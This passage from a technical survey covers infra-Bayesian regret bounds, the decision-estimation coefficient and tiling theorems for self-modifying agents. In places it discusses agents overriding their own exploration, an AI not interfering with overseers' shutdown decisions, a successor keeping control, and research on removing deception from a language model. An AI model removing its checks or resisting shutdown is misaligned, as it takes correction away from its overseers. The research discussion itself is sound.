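Z is the dimension of the parameter space, and W is the number of independent equations that define each credal set. R and the sine describe the geometry, and neither appears in the theory of ordinary bandits. The sine is small if a flat set meets the boundary of the set of all distributions at a shallow angle, and a smaller sine makes the bound worse. R and the sine cause little trouble for hypotheses that fix some conditional probabilities and leave others open, as in the medical example, where the sine is 1 and R is at most 12.

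The bound's constants are large. With Kosoy's suggested settings and the most favorable possible values of R and the sine, the agent must make more than a billion turns before the full bound for the dial falls below the most it could possibly lose. The rough calculation above suggests that the real loss is far smaller than the bound.

Regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T if the hypotheses differ enough in the following sense. Whenever a false hypothesis looks at least as good as the true one and leads the agent to a worse lever, the two hypotheses must allow clearly different outcomes for that lever. The dial does not meet this condition because equal chances fit every offset.

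Flatness excludes most hypotheses of the form "this lever pays at least a certain amount on average". Kosoy found that simple examples of this form often have poor bounds. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for the flat case yet, and Kosoy suspects this is because nobody has got around to it.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

In 2025, Appel and Kosoy developed a theory that covers many kinds of hypotheses at once. They started from the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses.

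Suppose an agent has an estimate of what each action leads to and must choose a mix of actions, p. Some hypotheses make nearly the same predictions as the estimate about the actions in p, so the next observations will not separate them from it. The agent should choose p so that its regret is low if any of these hypotheses is true. The coefficient is the regret that remains under the best mix:

dec(ε) = min over p of max over M of (best reward under M − average reward of p under M),

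where M ranges over the hypotheses whose squared distance from the estimate, averaged over p, is at most ε². The distance is the Hellinger distance, which is small when it takes a lot of data to tell two distributions apart.

For example, suppose ε is 0.05 and lever A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The agent estimates the same probability for lever B but is unsure. If it pulls each lever half the time, the hypotheses close to its estimate give B a probability between about 0.4 and 0.6. If B's true probability is 0.6, each pull of A loses 0.1 in expected reward, so the average loss per round is 0.05. If it is 0.4, each pull of B loses 0.1, and the average is again 0.05. Pulling B less often would leave a wider range of hypotheses, and pulling it more often would lose more reward if B is the worse lever. The coefficient is therefore about 0.05, the same as ε. With more rounds, the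 agent can use a smaller ε, about 1/√T for T rounds, so its total regret is about T × 1/√T = √T.

Credal sets required three changes. An estimate can agree with a hypothesis without being equal to it, as an estimate of 0.5 agrees with "between 0.3 and 0.7". Appel and Kosoy therefore measure distance in one direction only:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

This is zero whenever the estimate Ψ lies inside the hypothesis Φ. They also calculate the agent's reward under the estimate instead of under the hypothesis's worst case, because the real environment may be better for the agent than that worst case. They also make the cutoff at ε² gradual, so that a hypothesis at twice the allowed squared distance still gets half weight.

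The resulting algorithm has total regret of at most

2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total distance between the estimates and any true hypothesis, α limits how much the estimates overstate the reward, and δ is the chance that either limit fails. The α limit is needed because an estimate can fit a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from a lever whose actual reward is 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 fits the hypothesis perfectly but is 0.1 too high.

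The estimates come from a prediction market, as in Kosoy's 2017 forecaster. The market has one bettor for each hypothesis and an additional, pessimistic bettor that profits if the prices overstate the reward. The algorithm chooses prices that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so none of them can keep winning indefinitely. With a thousand hypotheses and δ at 1%, β is only about 12, no matter how long the algorithm runs.

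*New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, which announced these results, points out their close connection with logical induction. The market in logical induction had no useful convergence rates. The new market does, but it prices the outcomes of actions rather than mathematical sentences. The announcement adds that a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty needs metacognition.

If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep total regret below T^q for any q less than 1. Between the extremes, the theory is less exact than Foster's. For instance, if the coefficient shrinks like √ε and estimation is easy, the algorithm's regret may grow like T^(3/4), but the lower bound grows only like √T.

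For Kosoy's flat bandits, the new theory replaces Z² with Z in the regret bound, so with ten parameters the agent needs about a hundredth as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret. For episodes with states, where the total reward in an episode is at most about 1, the bound is L√(S³AT). It grows more slowly with T than Tian and colleagues' bound but faster with S. With rewards on the same scale, it is lower only once T exceeds roughly S⁷A, or 20 million episodes for 10 states and 2 actions. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient.

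### An open problem solved in 2026

In Appel and Kosoy's bound for episodes, Murphy chooses the next state and reward after seeing the agent's action. This can make the standard against which regret is measured very low. Suppose the agent scores a point for naming the side of a coin that Murphy will show. The agent can guarantee nothing if Murphy sees the guess first, but it can guarantee half a point on average by guessing at random if they move at the same time, as in Tian and colleagues' games.

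In November 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues proved in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* that √T regret is possible against the higher standard, settling an open question. OpenAI's GPT-6 helped them develop the algorithm and the proofs. Their bound is L^(3/2)S√(AT), where S is now the total number of states across all steps.

They also explained why algorithms like the one from 2020 tend not to improve on T^(2/3) regret. Such an algorithm estimates the future loss from each state separately, using past averages. Suppose the loss from a state is 0 for 990,000 episodes and then 1 in each of the last 10,000. By the end, the running average has risen only to 0.01. Over those last 10,000 episodes, the estimates given to the learner at the previous step add up to at most 100, while the real loss is 10,000. Discarding old data sooner would reduce this lag but make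 the estimates noisier.

The new algorithm instead evaluates complete tables of the values of all states, using the results of whole episodes. This is impractical because there are too many tables, more than 10²⁹ with five steps, two states at each step and 2,000 episodes. Finding a polynomial-time algorithm with a √T bound is still an open problem, both for Liu and colleagues' games and for Appel and Kosoy's episodes.

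| Result | Setting | Bound on total regret | Efficient algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, 2020 | Episodes, hidden opponent | L²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Kosoy, 2024 | Bandits with flat credal sets | Z²(R/sine)√(WT) | No |
| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | Bandits with flat credal sets | Z(R/sine)√(WT) | No |
| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | Episodes, Murphy sees each action | L√(S³AT) | No |
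| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Episodes, hidden opponent | L^(3/2)S√(AT) | No |

In all these settings, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so the amount of data no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Since 2020, though, better rates have come from algorithms that nobody can run on problems of any substantial size.

### Foolish behavior that low regret allows

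A critic argued in 2023 that general infra-Bayesian guarantees were weak even where learning succeeds. In the critic's main example, action X adds no loss and action Y adds a loss of 1. Observing 1 adds a loss of 10, and observing 0 adds none. The observations do not depend on the actions, so the agent should always choose X.

A policy that chooses Y for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and X forever after, can have low infra-Bayesian regret if the hypotheses treat every turn alike. A Murphy with enough control to produce the alternating pattern could show 1 every time instead. The agent would then lose 10 per turn, whereas under the alternating pattern it loses only 5, plus 1 for choosing Y. Murphy therefore never uses the pattern, and the fault does not affect the worst case. But a real environment may well alternate, and the agent would then keep losing the extra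 1 per turn forever.

The critic compared this to someone who has learned that a hot stove burns but believes that an evil god controls everything else. When the rain stops and the person finds a coin in their pocket, this good luck doesn't fit the theory, and the guarantee does not rule out the person touching the stove.

A more detailed hypothesis can remove a particular fault. Suppose the policy chooses Y when the 1s fall exactly on the square-free positions, those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any larger square. About 61% of positions are square-free, so this pattern gives a loss of 6.08 per turn without the fault and 7.08 with it. If the agent has the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0, Murphy can also show 1 on all the remaining positions, two thirds of the total, for a loss of 6.67 per turn. The fault therefore makes Murphy prefer the square-free pattern,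 so low regret under this hypothesis rules the fault out. An ordinary learner whose hypotheses are complete finite-state models lacks this protection.

One suggested repair was to add hypotheses in which everything unrelated to the stove causes at most some average loss. The period for that average is hard to choose. Longer and longer runs of bad luck can violate the bound over any fixed period, and a bound over a period tied to the agent's horizon may be impossible to test in time. For example, one hypothesis might be that the stove burns the agent for half its horizon and then turns things to gold. With γ = 0.999, testing this would take about 500 burns.

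Even the optimal policy for a prior can go wrong. For example, the observations might spell out a Morse code message promising a long run of 0s if the agent chooses Y until turn 1,000. The promise is false, and a new message then gives turn 10,000 instead. If the prior gives little weight to false messages, the agent can keep complying for nearly a fifth of its horizon. This can happen to both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents, though a prior that favors simple hypotheses might prevent it.

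Kosoy agreed that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but saw no reason why a natural algorithm would touch it. An optimistic learner follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it touches the stove only if such a hypothesis implies a benefit. Kosoy had difficulty formulating a stricter requirement. One version seemed to need random choices that Murphy cannot observe, which would interfere with the treatment of predictors. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never be certain that touching it has no hidden benefit.

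The theorems of 2024 and 2025 supply rates, but they bound the same kind of regret, so they still allow the failure in the alternating example. Regret in hindsight would reveal it. Always choosing X would have given a loss of 5 per turn, so the policy that chooses Y has a regret of 1 per turn. Efficient algorithms can keep this regret low in problems without states, but Tian and colleagues found an exponential barrier to doing so in games with a hidden opponent.

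As a partial compromise, Liu and colleagues compare the learner with the best guarantee against only the policies that the opponent actually used. If a fixed fair coin produces the observations, this standard is a loss of 5 per turn, and choosing Y shows up as regret. But if the opponent alternates between always showing 0 and always showing 1, one of its policies causes a loss of 10 per turn, so the standard is 10 and choosing Y doesn't show up as regret.

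### From these settings to predictors and successors

Small repeated puzzles with a predictor already fit Appel and Kosoy's general framework, because an "action" there can be a whole policy for one episode. In repeated counterfactual mugging, the agent would have two such actions, "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails", worth $4,950 and $0 on average. It could learn which is better as in any bandit problem. But it would have to learn by trying whole policies, and each further two-way choice doubles the number of policies. The bound for episodes with states avoids this growth by assuming that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. That assumption rules out a predictor that responds to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

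These bounds are harder to apply to a successor, because describing one exactly would take far too many states for any of them to be useful. An agent could use a coarser hypothesis, with a few states for whether the successor is in control and whether it is still doing its job. The theorems assume that the hypothesis class supplied to the agent already contains a true hypothesis of this kind, and that its guarantee is high enough to justify handing over control.

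The bounds also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. A bandit problem offers the same choices every round, and in the games each episode restarts regardless of what happened in the last one. Kosoy's thesis leaves a state that persists between rounds for future work, and the broader limit result requires that the agent can always recover. If a bad successor keeps control, the original agent has no later episode in which to use what it has learned.

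## Tiling theorems for probabilistic agents and their learning versions, 2013 to 2026

A regret bound limits how much reward an agent loses, but it does not show whether the agent would want to keep the algorithm that achieves the bound. A few researchers continued to work on that question after 2013, using probability instead of proof.

### Löb's theorem and probability

In 2013, Armstrong observed that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning by systems that assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about their own probabilities.

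The probabilistic counterpart of Löb's theorem would be that if a system proves "if I give A a probability of at least 90%, then A is true", it also proves A. This can fail when A is "2 + 2 = 5". Peano arithmetic cannot prove the corresponding sentence about its own proofs, but a probabilistic system may be able to prove the sentence about its probabilities. It proves that 2 + 2 is not 5, so it can also prove that it gives this fact a probability close to 1. If it can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that its probability for "2 + 2 = 5" is below 90%. The "if" sentence is then true because its first half is false, so the system can prove it without proving that 2 + 2 = 5.

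The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails at the step from □X to □□X. A system that is at least 90% sure of X can be nearly certain only that its probability for X is above 90% minus some margin. The margin can be arbitrarily small, but the proof works only if it is zero.

This removes an obstacle but does not establish any trust. The example works because the system already rejects 2 + 2 = 5, and a system that is 90% sure of its answer to an open question should not conclude that it is right. Demski later lost interest in the Löbian approach, partly because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and needed solutions that looked less suspicious. Demski also preferred to prove safety properties of a whole system, including that those properties tile, instead of requiring the agent to prove that each action is safe.

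### Trust as having no wish to modify

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues say that one decision-maker trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications. Each decision-maker is an agent at a single moment, so an agent's earlier self can trust or distrust its later one. The definition also covers people and AI systems. For example, an AI that trusts its overseers in this sense does not want to interfere when they decide whether to shut it down.

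A policy in the model is a table that lists an action for every observation. Observations include the agent's memory. Some actions, called self-modifying, overwrite other entries in the table. Each has an ordinary double that looks the same from outside, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. The policy's effective version replaces every self-modifying action with its double and already contains the entries that action would have written. It behaves identically to the original policy but never modifies itself.

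The first assumption, policy fairness, is that two policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. A fair environment may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk somewhere else, but not for being written in C++. Every tiling theorem needs some assumption of this kind, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying as they are.

The theorems concern two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT 1.0 considers each observation separately and picks the action with the highest expected utility under the agent's prior. UDT 1.1 chooses the actions for all possible observations together.

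**Theorem.** Under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Let π be a self-modifying policy and eff(π) its effective version.
2. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, its effective version is eff(π) itself.
3. So π and eff(π) have the same effective version, and by policy fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an ordinary policy that is just as good.

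Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". One calculation settles all the agent's actions in advance, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust. The theorem also leaves out the Vingean principle, because an agent that fills in the whole table knows everything its later self will do. A powerful agent in a large world could not settle every action in advance and would have to do some new thinking in each situation.

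### The red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect, but its separate decisions can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and has it choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

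UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and presses green on both occasions. UDT 1.0 has to guess what its other self does. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other self presses red, whatever it does now, then red has an expected payoff of $4 and green only $2. Red has the higher expected payoff whenever that chance is above two thirds. So it presses red, and if it reasons the same way on the other occasion, it ends up with $5. If the two occasions looked identical to the agent, they would share one entry in its table and it would choose green.

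If the agent can also press green and rewire itself to press green the second time, it prefers to do so because that option is worth $10. UDT 1.0 therefore does not tile.

The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming policy coordination, which means that if a policy has at least as high an expected utility as the agent's own, each of its actions, considered separately, must also look at least as good as the agent's own action. The button example violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but a single press of green looks worse.

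If fairness and coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some observation. Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy is just as good overall. Coordination then implies that the ordinary action the effective version takes at that observation looks at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

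The proof is valid, but it depends almost entirely on coordination, the assumption that the agent's separate decisions look good to it whenever they should. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". The proof does not require the agent to understand how its later self will choose.

### Trusting a choice not yet made

Their third theorem brings in that understanding. It covers only modifications that fix a single later action, and that action can't itself be a self-modification. There are four other assumptions:

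- Fine-grained fairness: modifying is worth the same as taking the ordinary double now, given that the later self would have chosen the imposed action anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax ("argmax" means the option with the highest value): the agent considers the best pair of one action now and one later. It expects at least as much from "my later self will take its part of the best pair" as from the best pair written out in full.
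- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also the one in the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which action this will produce.

The proof compares any self-modification with the best ordinary action.

1. By fine-grained fairness, the modification is worth the same as some pair of an ordinary action now and a particular action later.
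2. This is no more than the value of the best such pair.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, supposing that the later self does its part of the best pair, whatever that is.
4. By action coordination, a later self that follows UDT 1.0 does its part.
5. The agent is already certain that its later self follows UDT 1.0, so the supposition adds nothing. The modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action now.

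This proof respects the Vingean principle because the agent reasons about how its later self chooses without knowing what it will choose. M₁'s argument for building M₂ had a similar structure, but it relied on the soundness of M₂'s proofs instead of faith in joint argmax.

The agent's faith in its later choices is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found the move. An agent with limited computing time might know of one later action worth 0.7, yet expect only 0.6 from "whatever I turn out to think best". It would then rather commit to the action it knows about. Real agents can make this mistake because they aren't logically omniscient. The assumptions also require an agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The framework by Christiano and colleagues handles these without contradiction,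 but it is not computationally feasible.

Demski and colleagues expect that later theorems can allow more kinds of modification, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any finite time it has not yet seen all the consequences.

Demski followed this paper with *Communication & Trust*, which Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes as an incremental improvement. According to Demski's notes (abramdemski, 2025), the new idea was Garrabrant's suggestion to let instances of UDT communicate.

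### When the prior is no good

Demski and colleagues want to remove omniscience by basing UDT on a logical inductor. This creates a new difficulty, because UDT does what would have been best according to the agent's earliest beliefs, and an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything.

Demski and colleagues illustrate the behavior they want with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent pays $10 after heads to earn $100 after tails. The coin's bias is unknown, with all values equally likely, and the predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw. UDT thus acts as if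 it had updated on exactly the information the predictor takes into account. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, so that a bad starting point does little harm.

It is harder to say what such an agent observes when it thinks. Sam Eisenstat proposed treating the inductor's whole list of prices as an observation, so that every change in price becomes an ordinary Bayesian update. But an inductor could then be certain that its prices will never change, and any change would have probability zero. A tiling theorem for this kind of agent is still a conjecture.

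Demski approached learning theory from another direction in *Coherent Care*, an essay written while preparing the next tiling theorem. Demski argues that a puzzle is an unfair test of a decision theory if the agent's beliefs don't match what happens in the puzzle. In one well-known puzzle, a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer. If every CDT agent smokes, smoking doesn't indicate which of them have the lesion, and a CDT agent that believes otherwise is wrong about its own case. Demski would drop the requirement of accurate beliefs only if guarantees about what an agent can learn replaced it.

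### Promises and tests

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, had already set out such a guarantee for agents that choose. Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get, between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

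- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it infinitely often by doing what it recommends. In these tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i in round n, so a hypothesis that has lost all its money can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so any average overestimate does too.

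If one option guarantees a reward of at least L, and the agent has a practical way to identify it, a BRIA earns at least L on average in the limit. A hypothesis that recommends this option and estimates its reward at L never overestimates, so the agent's own estimate can fall below L only finitely often. Since the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, the rewards must reach L too. The infra-Bayesian guarantee has a similar form, although it comes from planning for a worst case. A BRIA also learns to take only box B in a repeated Newcomb's problem.

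Oesterheld and colleagues chose these conditions over vanishing regret because of problems in which the reward depends on the agent's own choice. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.5, or an option that gives 1 if the agent's program would take the 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Unless the agent can randomize unpredictably, the option it rejects would have given 0.5 more in every round. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box gets 0.75, though taking both would have given it 0.25 more. An agent that always takes both has no regret but gets only 0.25, so minimizing regret would lower its reward.

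This is a good objection to measuring regret against the options the agent did not take, but it does not apply to regret measured against other policies. Always taking the 0.5 is the best an agent can do in the first problem without randomizing, and always taking one box is the best policy in the second, so both policies have zero regret by that standard.

For tiling, the main weakness of BRIAs is that they are myopic. Their conditions cover only the reward in the current round, not a choice's effect on later rounds, but an agent builds a successor for the sake of those later rounds. The theory also gives no convergence rates. Finally, BRIAs generally choose as EDT recommends in Newcomb-like problems, and EDT agents have reason to modify themselves before a counterfactual mugging.

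### Errors that vanish on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated working note, combines BRIAs with the third theorem from *Understanding Trust*. It cites a manuscript from September 2025. Its author is very probably Eduard Kapelko. The note appeared on the website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics whose listed projects include a "cyclic ablation paper" on removing deception from a language model, and Kapelko (2025) reported that experiment in *Cyclic Ablation*.

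In the note's setup, the agent faces the same pair of decisions in every round, one now and one later. Let w(a, b) be the average reward for taking ordinary action a now and action b later, and let v be the highest value of w. In round t, the agent chooses the pair cₜ.

The note first shows that if faith in joint argmax holds up to an error of ε, no modification looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. This is correct because the proof uses faith only once and no other step multiplies the error. It then shows that the average of v − w(cₜ) goes to zero for a BRIA. Following a hypothesis that recommends the best pair and promises slightly less than v yields at least the promised reward on average, so the agent's estimates, and then its rewards, must approach v.

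Action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure can also fail, and each failure adds an error. If two suppositions agree except when some unlikely event happens, their expected utilities differ by at most the sum of the event's probabilities under the two suppositions. If that probability is 2% under both, the error is at most 0.04, and this calculation is also correct.

The note's assumptions are a bigger problem than its calculations. The BRIA chooses both actions of a pair together, so the later one is not really a new decision. Demski and colleagues found the same fault in their theorem for UDT 1.1. The note's main theorem also assumes that the truly best action now is not a self-modification. This is already the tiling property, stated for true values instead of the agent's estimates, and the theorem adds only that the estimates eventually agree with it. The note also claims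 that its conditions on learning are necessary. Part of its argument is that a trader could exploit an inductor that violated them, but this does not show that the agent would want to modify itself.

The main theorem needs two more conditions. One action now must be best whatever the agent does later, and the choice now must carry no information about the choice later. An example in the note shows what goes wrong without this independence:

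| Action now | Reward if the later action is X | Reward if the later action is Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B in both columns. But if the agent expects to do Y later after choosing A, and X after choosing B, then A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8, so it chooses B. It would get 0.9 if it could choose A and force its later self to do X, so it wants to modify itself. The agent had the same incentive in the two-button example. The pattern also resembles Newcomb's problem, so the independence condition excludes Newcomb-like connections between an agent's own choices.

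The note replaces independence with a weaker condition, that the action the agent actually takes now is the best one whatever it does later. An agent can check this against its own estimates. But the agent may have to give up the best pair overall, and the theorem still assumes that the truly best action is not a self-modification.

### The wish to modify and regret

A second version of the result needs neither independence nor the assumption about the truly best action. Instead, the agent commits to trying every pair infinitely often while the share of rounds it spends exploring goes to zero. For example, it could explore in round t with probability 1/√t, or about 200 of the first 10,000 rounds and 2,000 of the first million.

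By fine-grained fairness, a modification is worth the same as some ordinary pair, so its value is at most v. The agent's present choice is worth w(cₜ). Therefore

value of modifying − value of not modifying ≤ v − w(cₜ).

The right-hand side is the agent's regret in round t. If average regret goes to zero, so does the average advantage of modifying. Exploration also makes the agent's estimates match the true values, so the agent stops expecting an advantage from modifying. It can learn what a modification is worth without carrying it out, by trying the equivalent ordinary pair.

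This inequality connects regret bounds to tiling and does not depend on BRIAs, which provide no rate. An algorithm with a known regret bound in the same setting could provide one. If its total regret over T rounds were about √T, the total advantage of modifying over a million rounds would be at most about 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

Serious lapses are still possible with an average that small. A total of 1,000 could come from 1,000 rounds in which modifying gains the agent a full point, and a single permanent modification could affect every later round. The theorem avoids permanent changes only because its modifications fix one later action and leave the rest of the agent alone. Exploration rounds are among the most dangerous, because an agent about to try a bad pair has the most to gain by overriding itself. The note assumes the agent stays committed to exploring, although Everitt and colleagues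 had warned that an agent may remove its own exploration.

Exploration also requires the agent to try every pair, including any disastrous ones, so the theorem does not address traps. The rewards for each pair must have a constant average, and the decisions must recur. According to the note, this approach does not work for an agent that decides only once. The proof uses the prices of a single inductor to compare modifying with not modifying. The note leaves open the case of a successor with its own inductor, including a smarter one.

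Keeping the learning algorithm fixed and letting only what it learns change would avoid some of these difficulties. A commenter suggested this to Demski as an easier goal than full self-improvement, and tentatively put Kosoy's work in the same category. Demski replied that without knowing what algorithms such a system has learned, nobody can rule out that they include agents with their own views on self-improvement. Knowing what the system converges to would not be enough, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge.
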